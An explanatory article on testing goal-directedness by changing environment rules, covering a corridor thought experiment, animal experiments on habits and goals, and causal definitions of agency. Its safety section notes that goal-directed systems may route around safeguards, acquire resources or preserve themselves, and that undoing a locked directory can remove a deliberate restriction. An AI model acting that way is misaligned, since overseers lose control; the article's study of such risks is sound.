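# In-context adaptation to changed environment rules as a test of goal-directedness

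## What the test asks and the terms it uses

In-context adaptation to changed environment rules is a behavioural test for AI systems. An experimenter changes the effects of a system's actions, without changing its goal or internal parameters, and observes whether the system finds another way to reach that goal. Psychologists ran tests of this kind on animals long before anyone tried them on neural networks. Some AI researchers take success as evidence that a system pursues a goal rather than just repeating what used to work. Others doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a system pursues a goal.

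The simplest version uses a corridor of five squares, with the goal at the right end and the system starting in the middle. Button A moves the system one square right with probability 0.9 and one square left otherwise. Button B does the reverse. At the left wall, a leftward move leaves the system where it is. Reaching the goal ends the run, and the next run starts from the middle. After enough runs, the system presses A almost every time. Then the experimenter swaps the two buttons without telling the system, so that A moves it left with probability 0.9 and B moves it right with the same probability.

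The system may keep pressing A, drift to the left wall and stay there. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing an action after it has stopped working. It suggests that the system presses A out of habit when it is in the corridor, rather than to reach the right end. But there are other possible explanations. Slips happened before the swap too, so a single leftward move proves very little, and a system that treats the first one as a slip is responding sensibly. Language models can also get stuck repeating their output. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, in a task where a model may measure the same block many times, because a long string of measurements could reflect either diligence or such a loop.

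The system might also start pressing both buttons at random. It might be searching for what the buttons now do, or it might have no other behaviour left once the familiar pattern breaks. Random pressing reaches the goal in 14 presses on average, against about 2.5 for a system that holds down the correct button, so with a generous time limit both would pass a test that only counts successes.

Researchers are most interested in relearning, in which the system presses A a few times, ends up further left, then switches to B and makes steady progress. It seems to have chosen buttons based on where they moved it. But a crude rule such as "change buttons after two setbacks" would produce the same button presses.

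Finally, the system may stop pressing, or report that it cannot finish. Everitt and colleagues built a task in which a model stacks blocks into a tower, the tower collapses at a height fixed in advance, and the model can rebuild or quit. They treat rebuilding as a natural sign of goal-directedness. Quitting is harder to interpret, since a system might quit because the goal has little influence on its behaviour or because it cannot find another way to reach the goal.

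### States, policies and context

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard definitions. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the number of the square. An action is a button press. The environment dynamics are the rules that determine what happens next, given the present state and action. They are written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Before the swap, p(4 | 3, A) = 0.9 and p(2 | 3, A) = 0.1. After the swap, p(4 | 3, A) = 0.1 and p(2 | 3, A) = 0.9.

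A reward is a number the system receives for what it does, such as 1 for reaching the right end of the corridor and 0 for everything else. It expresses the goal the experimenter has set, and the test is meant to find out whether the system pursues that goal. The policy, π(a | s), is the rule the system uses to pick actions based on what it has observed, and it may be probabilistic. An episode is one run through the corridor.

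A neural network's policy depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) defined an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They held that a policy learned by reinforcement learning will generally fail this condition because it is frozen once training ends.

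A system can still adapt without changing its weights if it receives context, a record of what it has met so far, as input together with the current observation. The policy then becomes π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s, C), where θ stands for the weights and C for the context. Each press adds to C but leaves θ unchanged. Suppose the context holds two entries, "square 3, pressed A, arrived at 2" and "square 2, pressed A, arrived at 1". If training has produced weights that make B more probable after records like these, the system will tend to press B. If someone erases the context, it goes back to pressing A.

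In-context adaptation is a change in a frozen model's behaviour caused by what it has encountered in its context. Meta-reinforcement learning can produce this ability by training a network across many tasks until it can learn a new one without weight changes. Some networks keep a record of their experience in an internal state that they update at each step. For a language model, the record is usually text. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), for instance, a fixed template writes each past attempt and its reward into the model's input.

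A model can change its behaviour without using its context well, for example by becoming erratic. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of adaptation in changing environments, proposes a counterfactual check. The tester gives the model the same observation with two different contexts and sees whether its policy shifts in the direction each context implies. In square 3, the model should choose A if its context records rightward moves after A, and B if it records leftward moves after A. The shift must also improve performance under the current rules.

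### What changes, when, and with how much notice

An experimenter can change many things about the corridor besides the buttons' effects, and experiments often mix them.

| What changes | Example in the corridor | Best button afterwards | Evidence available to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A and B trade effects | B | A now leads left |
| Goal | The goal moves to the left end | B | A still leads right, but no reward follows |
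| Layout | The corridor grows to nine squares | A | The goal lies further away |
| Appearance | The buttons get new names | A | New names, old effects |

Swapping the buttons and moving the goal both make B the right choice, so the two changes look the same in a log of button presses, but they test different things. After a goal swap, which reverses or replaces the goal while the dynamics stay fixed, everything the system has learned about the buttons still holds. After a change in dynamics, the system has to relearn what the buttons do. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a study of networks that predict the result of an action from earlier examples, makes the same distinction between the context, which carries information about the dynamics, and the goal, which specifies the desired outcome. It measures both prediction accuracy and navigation success, which is sensible because a system could have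 a good world model (an internal representation that allows it to predict the effects of actions) and use it poorly.

The nine-square corridor and the renamed buttons can be called placebo changes, which are visible changes that don't alter the best action. They are useful as controls. If a system switches to B whenever the buttons are renamed, its switch to B after a real swap is much weaker evidence of goal-directedness.

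In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid, then rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Performance did not differ significantly. These changes affected the layout and, when the start and goal were swapped, the goal's position. "Up" still meant up throughout, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if "up" began to move it down. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests a change in appearance alone. In a simulated web shop, the command "search" becomes "query" in one version and the arbitrary symbol "z1" in another, and does the same job under each name.

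Tests of dynamics alone are rare. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) catalogued 55 environments for testing whether trained systems cope with new conditions. Nineteen of them varied the dynamics, but only one varied the dynamics alone. According to the survey, this is because moving objects or changing how they look is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Thirty-four of the 55 environments mixed several kinds of variation, and when a system does worse in a mixed environment, it is hard to say which change was responsible.

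Run and Ding list a change in what an action means separately from a change in dynamics, so the corridor swap would be a change of action semantics under their classification. Here, both kinds count as changes in dynamics because both alter what follows from a given action in a given state.

The timing of the change matters because a habit can come from the system's weights or from its context. If the experimenter swaps the buttons before the first press, the context is empty, and any preference for A must come from the weights. If the swap comes after twenty good runs, the context also holds a long, now misleading record of A leading right. Run and Ding regard this as the central case, where old and new evidence share one context and the system must work out which evidence still applies. They distinguish it from tests where the change falls between episodes and comes with a clean description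 of the new task, and from tests where the experimenter wipes the history when the rules change. A system could do well on both kinds of test and still fail when the rules change halfway through a run.

An experimenter can tell the system that A and B have swapped effects, or leave it to discover the change from its own failures. Run and Ding point out that if the system is told, success mostly shows that it can use an instruction.

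Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use both conditions on language models that work by typing commands into a computer. In one of their examples, a model's usual solution writes a file to a certain directory, and the experimenters make that directory read-only. The task and the grading stay the same. They define the adaptation gap as

adaptation gap = P<sub>base</sub> − P<sub>novel</sub>,

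where P<sub>base</sub> is the success rate in the original environment and P<sub>novel</sub> the rate in the changed one. They also run a disclosed variant, in which the instructions state the change but give no advice on what to do about it. If the sign restores most of the lost successes, the trouble lay largely in working out what had changed. Whatever loss remains comes from the difficulty of acting well under the new conditions. The gap needs reading alongside the success rates themselves, because a system that fails everywhere has a gap of zero.

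### From behaviour to goals

None of these quantities measures a goal, so any claim about a goal has to be inferred from them. Two inferences are at issue. The first is from adaptation to the presence of a goal (the system found a new route, so its behaviour must have been aimed at the destination). The second is from failure to adapt to the absence of a goal (the system kept pressing A, so the destination made no difference to it). Either inference could hold without the other, so each needs its own defence.

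Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on how its actions affect some outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, regard adaptation as its most important sign. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off. A system that switches buttons when the buttons' effects change seems to adapt in much the same way.

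However, the same switch can have other causes. A language model has learned from many texts in which people try one thing, fail and try another, and it may switch to B because such texts usually continue that way. This is pattern completion, which means producing the continuation that training data make likely, whether or not it serves a goal. Even if the switch does serve a goal, the corridor doesn't show which one, because reaching the right end and collecting the reward happen together. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that behavioural measures depend on how one defines "goal" and "agent", that the definitions fail outside toy examples, and that a goal need not be something inside the system.

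Failure is weak evidence against goal-directedness unless one knows what the system was able to do. To relearn the corridor, a system has to register that it moved left, remember several such moves, and distinguish a change of rules from a run of slips. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. Language-model agents, including the leading ones, did poorly in grids they could only partly observe, so the team gave its agent a view of the whole grid. A silent swap of buttons rules out that kind of help, because the system cannot observe the new rule. Everitt and colleagues account for ability by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. A model can therefore be fully goal-directed on a task that it does badly.

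AI safety researchers care whether a system pursues a goal or follows a routine because a goal-directed system is harder to contain. When its usual path is blocked, it looks for another, which may bypass a safeguard, whereas a system following a routine stops. Kenton and colleagues add that competent pursuit of a goal can go wrong in situations the designers did not foresee, and that many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides the relevant properties into capabilities, which are what a system can do when it tries, and propensities, which bear on whether it would use those capabilities to undermine human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations when making decisions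 about releasing models.

The read-only directory test shows that useful and worrying adaptation can involve the same actions. One way to pass is to restore write access and continue the task, which Singh and colleagues give as an example of adapting. A user would want this if the directory had become read-only by accident, but if an administrator locked it to stop the system, the same commands remove a deliberate restriction.

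## Tests in animals: changing what an action leads to

An older animal experiment resembles the corridor with swapped buttons. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks in a straight runway with a cup of food that moved whenever they did. Half of the chicks could reach the cup only by walking away from it. Most of the time these chicks ran after it instead, and psychologists disagree about whether they were pursuing a goal.

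### Chicks and a moving food cup

Hershberger used 40 cockerel chicks, four days old when training began. They lived in small cages, in a box that was dark for all but five minutes of each hour, so they had barely walked anywhere. To train a chick, he set it beside the cup and let it eat. The chicks had no practice at walking to the cup in the runway, so any tendency to approach it came from something other than such practice. This would be like swapping the buttons in the corridor before the first press.

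During the test, photocells tracked the chick's shadow and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other 20 it moved half as far. Suppose the cup starts at a distance d, the chick walks a distance x towards it, and the cup moves m times as far as the chick. Then

gap = d − (1 − m)x.

In a normal runway m is 0, and the chick reaches the cup after walking d. With m = 0.5 it has to walk 2d. With m = 2 the gap is d + x, so every step towards the cup widens the gap, and the chick can close it only by walking d in the opposite direction.

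Hershberger also split each group of 20 in half. For ten chicks, only the cup moved. The other ten stood inside a bottomless box that slid along the runway, so everything they could see moved with the cup. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food. The chick started 7.6 cm from the cup, then farther away after four successes in a row.

| What moved | How far it moved | Success in the test | Success in a normal runway |
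|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| Everything in view | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| The cup alone | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| The cup alone | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The last column comes from ten extra trials on the final day, with the motor off and the cup 53.3 cm away. Half of the chicks in the first row had never got past the 7.6 cm start while the runway was moving, but in these trials the group reached the food almost every time. So the chicks were hungry and could walk to food. But these trials don't show why they walked to it, because a chick that automatically heads for anything associated with food would do just as well.

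The chicks whose cup moved half as far were also in a changed environment, and they coped easily. They didn't need to learn anything about the change, because walking towards the cup still worked and only took longer. This makes it a placebo change. An experimenter who ran only that condition would have recorded near-perfect adaptation.

### A control loop or a reflex

Hershberger took his hypothesis from William Powers, who held that organisms act to make what they perceive match what they intend to perceive. A thermostat similarly compares the room's temperature with a target and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, a cold room makes it start cooling, and the cooler keeps running as the room gets colder. The thermostat still has its target, but the feedback is now reversed.

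In Hershberger's view, the same thing happened to the chicks. A chick intends to see the cup get larger, and its muscles carry this out automatically. It can choose what to approach but not whatever leg movements that requires. On this reading, the chicks had an intended outcome throughout and failed because the runway had reversed their feedback. Hershberger adds that some control systems can reorganise themselves after such a reversal, and Powers thought organisms could too, if they survived long enough.

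This is hard to judge from success rates, as Chick No. 3 shows. His whole surroundings moved, and he succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials. He did it by facing the side wall and stepping sideways until he saw a strip of shiny tape above the cup, then lowering his head to eat. If he stopped in the wrong place and looked at the cup, he chased it away like the other chicks, although he gave up sooner. He had found a way to avoid the problem, but his approach to the cup itself had not adapted.

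By contrast, the chicks whose cup alone moved improved at first and then got worse. A strip of tape on the runway wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and each of these chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. With practice, they began to turn too early, and once they had turned towards the cup, they chased it. Hershberger thinks they were torn between the tape and the food.

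In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson (1995) set a stricter standard for goals. They accept that an animal acts for a goal only if experiments show that its action rests on a belief about what the action does and a desire for the result. A chick that keeps running at a retreating cup doesn't seem to act on such a belief. The simplest alternative is that the sight of food triggers approach, regardless of the result. Psychologists call this kind of response Pavlovian, and *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes the chicks as having to overcome a Pavlovian bias.

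Allen and Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked (an omission schedule). Without food, the signal stopped attracting the pigeon and the pecking died out. Because the pigeon was no longer pecking, food arrived again, the signal became attractive again, and the pecking returned. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it revived the pecking.

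This is good evidence about the pigeon but less conclusive about the chicks. Hershberger reports a rise and fall only for the chicks whose cup alone moved, and his explanation, the pull of the tape against the pull of the food, does not involve signals gaining and losing strength. Both readings also predict the main result, because a reversed control loop and a Pavlovian response would both make a chick run after the cup, and both would succeed in a normal runway.

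The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a goal. If goal-directedness means that behaviour depends on how actions affect an outcome, most of the chicks showed little of it in this runway, even if an intended perception was guiding them. If having a target is enough, they were goal-directed but stuck. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude from their failure that the food made no difference to them.

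### Testing desires and beliefs

Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, gives the usual operational version of Heyes and Dickinson's standard, in which behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on both the relation between action and outcome and the value of the outcome. Experimenters can therefore test for it in two ways, by changing either the relation or the value while keeping the other fixed.

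The rival explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes around 1900. He concluded that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning that the response produces the result. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. On this account, the cat pulls the string because it is in the box, not because it expects to get out, even though earlier escapes strengthened the response.

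Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats' lever pressing depends on the current value of the food it earns. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received a second type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Blaisdell explains that they did this away from the lever, by pairing the food with a mild toxin. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't account for the difference.

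In this procedure, called outcome devaluation, the lever delivers no food during the test. If it did, a rat might press, taste food it now disliked, and gradually stop, which Thorndike's account also predicts. To press less without that feedback, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Blaisdell describes a sharper 1985 test by Colwill and Rescorla. Their rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After one reward lost its value, the rats cut back only on the action that had earned it.

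Devaluation leaves the effects of the action alone. To change those, experimenters use contingency degradation, which weakens the relation between the action and the food. A simple measure of the relation is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose food follows a press with probability 0.1 and never comes otherwise, so that ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering free food with probability 0.1 whenever the rat doesn't press, which reduces ΔP to zero. A press is still as likely to produce food as before, so a simple habit should persist, but a rat that presses to get food no longer has a reason to. Free food also makes the rat less hungry, which could itself reduce pressing, so a careful experimenter trains two actions with two different foods, gives one of the foods for free, and checks whether the rat mainly abandons the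 action that produced it.

The experimenter can also make ΔP negative by having presses prevent the food. *The three principles of action* uses this version as its example and predicts that a rat acting from habit will keep pressing, while a goal-directed rat will stop. ΔP is also negative in the pigeon's omission schedule, the chicks' runway and the corridor after the swap. In the corridor, button A's probability of moving the system right is 0.8 higher than button B's before the swap and 0.8 lower after it.

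Heyes and Dickinson describe how a failure on such a test can mislead. Rats that have learned, while hungry, to work for sugar water don't change how hard they work when they are made thirsty instead, unless they have previously drunk sugar water and eaten food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who expected thirst to change the drink's value to them could easily conclude that rats without this experience were acting from habit, when they had never had the chance to learn what the drink was worth to a thirsty rat.

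Heyes and Dickinson insist on testing animals under unusual conditions. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so a response that isn't based on a belief will often look sensible there. Observers can distinguish it from a response that is based on a belief only when actions stop having their usual effects. Training can fit an AI system to its usual environment in much the same way.

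### Changing rewards and changing routes

In reinforcement learning terms, devaluation changes the reward for arriving in a state, whereas the button swap changes the transitions between states. An agent can adapt to one change and fail to adapt to the other, depending on what it stores.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, compare three kinds of agent. A model-free agent stores a value for each state or action, built up from past rewards, and has no record of where that value came from. A model-based agent stores the individual transitions and rewards and works out the consequences of a choice when it has to make one. The third kind uses a successor representation, a stored forecast of which states it will visit later, starting from where it is now. It calculates the value of a state as

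V(s) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent expects when starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. This is much quicker than working through every step, because the forecast is already there. But the forecast depends on the transitions that were in force when the agent learned it.

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on people. Participants first learned two routes. State 1 led to state 3 and then state 5, which paid $10, while state 2 led to state 4 and then state 6, which paid $1. They preferred to start in state 1. They then learned about a change while starting from states 3 and 4, without revisiting states 1 and 2. In reward revaluation, the payments in states 5 and 6 were swapped. In transition revaluation, the payments stayed the same, but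 state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Both changes made state 2 the better place to start.

| Agent | Value of states 1 and 2 after the reward change | Value after the transition change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | $10 and $1 (wrong) | $10 and $1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | $1 and $10 (right) | $10 and $1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | $1 and $10 (right) | $1 and $10 (right) |

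These figures ignore the discount on later visits. After the reward change, the agent with stored forecasts still correctly predicts that state 1 leads to state 5, and it has learned that state 5 now pays $1. After the transition change, it makes the same prediction, which is now wrong, because it has updated its forecasts only for states 3 and 4. It would have to start from states 1 and 2 again to update the forecasts for those states.

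People adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards changed, which suggests that they partly rely on stored forecasts. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. Participants searched for cash in a virtual apartment with ten states, and the experimenters later changed either the rewards or the transitions near the end of the routes. The study was about alcohol use, but one group consisted of 130 low-risk drinkers in a setting unrelated to alcohol. This group adapted well when the rewards changed. When the transitions changed, they were no more likely to switch routes than in a control condition where switching was a mistake.

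This failure doesn't suggest that people didn't want the money, since they had followed the best route before the change and had been told to watch for changes. Why they failed is less clear. They did well when a large reward appeared in a state they had rarely visited, which an ordinary successor representation should handle badly. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that people make forecasts as if they were choosing at random, and the other is that they plan step by step but learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards. The researchers favour the first, mixed with some model-free learning, but can't rule out the second.

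The corridor is easier than this in one respect: after the buttons swap effects, the system encounters the new transitions in the same squares where it has to choose, so even an agent that relies on stored forecasts can correct them there. A harder version would change a button's effect near the goal, let the system practise only there, and then have it choose a route from the far end.

### The two-step task

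Psychologists often use the two-step task to test for planning in people, and researchers have since given it to language models. In a typical version, the left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room 30% of the time, and the right door does the reverse. Each room sometimes gives a reward, and the chance of a reward drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Model-free learners and planners, who use the transition probabilities, respond differently after a rare transition. Suppose a player takes the left door, lands in the blue room, which that door rarely leads to, and wins. A model-free learner tends to choose the left door again because a win followed it. A planner should switch to the right door, which leads to the blue room 70% of the time. If the player wins nothing in the blue room, the model-free learner tends to leave the left door, while the planner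 has more reason to stay with it. After a common transition, both respond the same way, so a tester compares how wins and losses affect the next choice after common and after rare transitions.

The task is seriously limited as a test of changed rules because the payouts change constantly but the doors keep the same probabilities throughout. Musial and colleagues therefore class it as a kind of reward revaluation, and point out that an agent using a successor representation can make choices in it that seem goal-directed. An agent may use its knowledge of the transitions well in this task and still be unable to revise that knowledge when the doors change.

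### What each test isolates

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a good response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | What the result is worth | Connecting the action with its result and the result's current value |
| Contingency degradation | Whether the result depends on the action | Noticing that the action no longer helps |
| Reversed runway | The direction that leads to the food | Suppressing a strong tendency to approach |
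| Transition revaluation | A later step on a known route | Working out what the change means for an earlier choice |
| Two-step task | The payouts, while the transitions stay fixed | Using known transitions to judge a choice |

Swapping the buttons in the corridor tests only the belief half of Heyes and Dickinson's standard. To test the desire half, the experimenter would have to make the right end worthless, let the system learn this outside the corridor, and then see whether it still goes to the right end. Passing both tests is much better evidence of a goal than relearning the buttons alone, because Thorndike's cats could also learn a new response if it was rewarded and the old one no longer was.

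The result also depends on how long the animal has practised. According to Carvalho and colleagues, rats tend to press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Well-practised rats can also fail to adjust when their surroundings change. Blaisdell cites a 1908 experiment in which Carr and Watson shortened an alley in a maze that their rats knew well, and the rats ran into the end wall.

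One explanation, which Carvalho and colleagues take from Daw and colleagues, is that the brain can either plan or use learned values, and relies on whichever is more certain. The learned values are unreliable early on, but after long practice they are often more reliable than planning, so using them makes sense until something changes. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues reproduced a similar division in an artificial agent made of two neural networks. They pushed one network to stay simple, and the other could override it. The agent learned to walk to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. The agent followed the cue when both networks were working, but when the researchers disabled the overriding network, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place.

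The effect of long training isn't universal, as Rescorla and Colwill (1985) found in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Some apparent habits may also come from the problem with the thirsty rats. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Blaisdell likewise attributes early failures to find devaluation effects to rats not having tasted the food again after it lost its value.

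A system that switches buttons when the outcome changes after twenty successful runs might therefore keep pressing A when it changes after two thousand. An experimenter who tested the system only after two thousand runs would see it persevere with A, and could easily miss that it had once chosen buttons based on their outcomes.

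## The causal argument: why adaptation counts as evidence of a goal

Heyes and Dickinson wanted to know what an animal believes about its actions. Kenton and colleagues proposed a similar test for agents that doesn't mention beliefs. They ask whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues reason that an agent acts because of what it expects to follow. A firm sets a price to make a profit, and would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe may be exactly the right size for reducing the flow, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. We can tell the firm from the rock only by asking what each would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier definition for leaving this out. It counts a system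 as an agent if an objective gives a short description of what the system actually does, and the rock could meet that condition.

### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances are

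P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

If the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25, the two figures swap, and the mouse does better by heading away from the square where the cheese usually is. This is a small-scale version of the button swap. In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice depends only on whether p and q are on the same side of one half.

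| p | q | Cheese after going right | Cheese after going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

The last row is a placebo change. The ice is worse than at the start, but going right is still the correct choice. In the fourth row, two changes cancel out, so a mouse that has adapted to both behaves like one that has noticed neither. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the policy responds.

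### Mechanisms and timing

They draw the example as a graph in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Each of these three variables also has a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that determines it. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for the choice, p for the position, and q for the cheese. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second.

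Many physical mechanisms have no such arrows between them. For instance, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in every country, however high the land is. In the mouse's case, arrows run from p and q to the policy, from the consequences back to the choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a kind of backwards causality, though nothing travels back in time. The mouse has learned what its choices lead to, and this shapes its policy.

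The mouse can only respond to a change it has had a chance to learn about. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the policy is fixed, which the agent can take into account, from those made afterwards, which it can't. Suppose the mouse plays many episodes and learns only from earlier ones. If the experimenter makes the ice worse in every episode, the mouse can adapt. If the ice is worse only in a single late episode, the mouse will make its usual choice, but this isn't evidence that it lacks a goal.

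A silent button swap in the corridor mixes the two. The system can't account for the swap on its first press, but by the tenth it may have seen enough to do so.

### Telling a means from an end

The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese, so it isn't yet clear whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenter can give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it lands. Once the mouse has learned this, it has no reason to respond to the ice if it only wants cheese. If it still compensates for changes in p, it must value the position for its own sake.

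Another cut separates a choice from a reflex. The experimenter makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses, then moves the cheese. A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should stop responding, because its choice no longer makes any difference. A mouse that automatically turns towards the smell of cheese would keep turning, much as the pigeon in the omission schedule kept returning to its signal. (This assumes that an agent doesn't change its choice for no reason when all its options are equally good, and Kenton and colleagues make that assumption explicitly.)

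The first cut can also distinguish between the two possible goals in the corridor, reaching the right end and collecting the reward. The experimenter could give the reward at random, regardless of where the system is, let the system learn this, and then swap the buttons. A system whose goal is to reach the right end should still switch to B, while one whose goal is to collect the reward has no reason to switch.

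### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues proved that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the outcomes they serve, provided that several assumptions hold. The most important is that every agent chooses the best available policy under every intervention. The procedure will therefore find any ideal agents in a system, but this doesn't mean that everything that passes the tests is an agent. The researchers accept that without their assumptions the procedure can produce false positives, and the crude rule "change buttons after two setbacks" could be one.

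The answer also depends on which variables the tester includes. If the tester's model of the corridor leaves out the reward, the procedure will label the right end as the goal, even if the system goes there only for the reward.

The method can still uncover influence that a designer has missed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a content recommender's incentive to shift people's opinions by rewarding it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But engineers commonly build such models from past user data. If people responded to recommendations differently, that data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would thus be adapting to its own effect on people's opinions, so that influence is goal-directed under this definition.

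### Thermostats and frozen networks

The thermostat connected to a cooler isn't an agent under this definition. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a corridor with swapped buttons would have produced a policy that presses B, so the training process is an agent even though the frozen policy generally isn't. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

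This conclusion about frozen policies assumes that a network cannot adjust how it acts in response to a change after training ends, but in-context adaptation allows it to do so.

Whether a frozen network's policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete rule for turning every possible context into an action, the policy hasn't changed and has only received a new input. If it means the network's current way of choosing buttons in each square, the policy has changed. The mouse example favours the second reading, because Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to adapt its decision rule between episodes and don't require it to change how it learns. It seems that a frozen network that adapts between runs should be treated the same way.

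MacDermott and colleagues also count in-context learning as adaptation. They borrow a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that ranks systems by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They suggest language models belong at the top, partly because people can teach them in the prompt.

One objection is that this counts too many systems as agents. An engineer could give the thermostat the extra rule "if the room gets colder while the heating is on, reverse the output". The thermostat would then cope with the cooler, but nobody would say that it had acquired a purpose. The best reply is probably that it has adapted to only one change, which its designer foresaw, and that agency comes in degrees.

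### Four measures of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring adaptation by its speed, effectiveness, robustness and retargetability.

Speed is how quickly behaviour changes after an intervention. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. In the corridor, the right speed depends on how likely the system expects a swap to be. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the buttons having been swapped. Each leftward move after pressing A is nine times as likely if the buttons have been swapped, so the odds of a swap rise from about 1:1,000 to 9:1,000, 81:1,000, 729:1,000 and then 6,561:1,000. A swap becomes the better bet only after the fourth such move. If the system had expected a swap in one run out of ten, two moves would have been enough. A slow switch may therefore reflect a reasonable expectation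 that rules rarely change, not a weak goal.

Effectiveness compares a system's performance with and without the intervention. Regret, another common measure, is the shortfall from the best possible performance. The choice between them matters because some changes make a task harder for every system. A system that always presses the right button needs about 2.5 presses in the original corridor and about 5 in the nine-square one, so its performance drops even though its regret is zero. Effectiveness can therefore fall just because the task got harder, and the adaptation gap has the same weakness.

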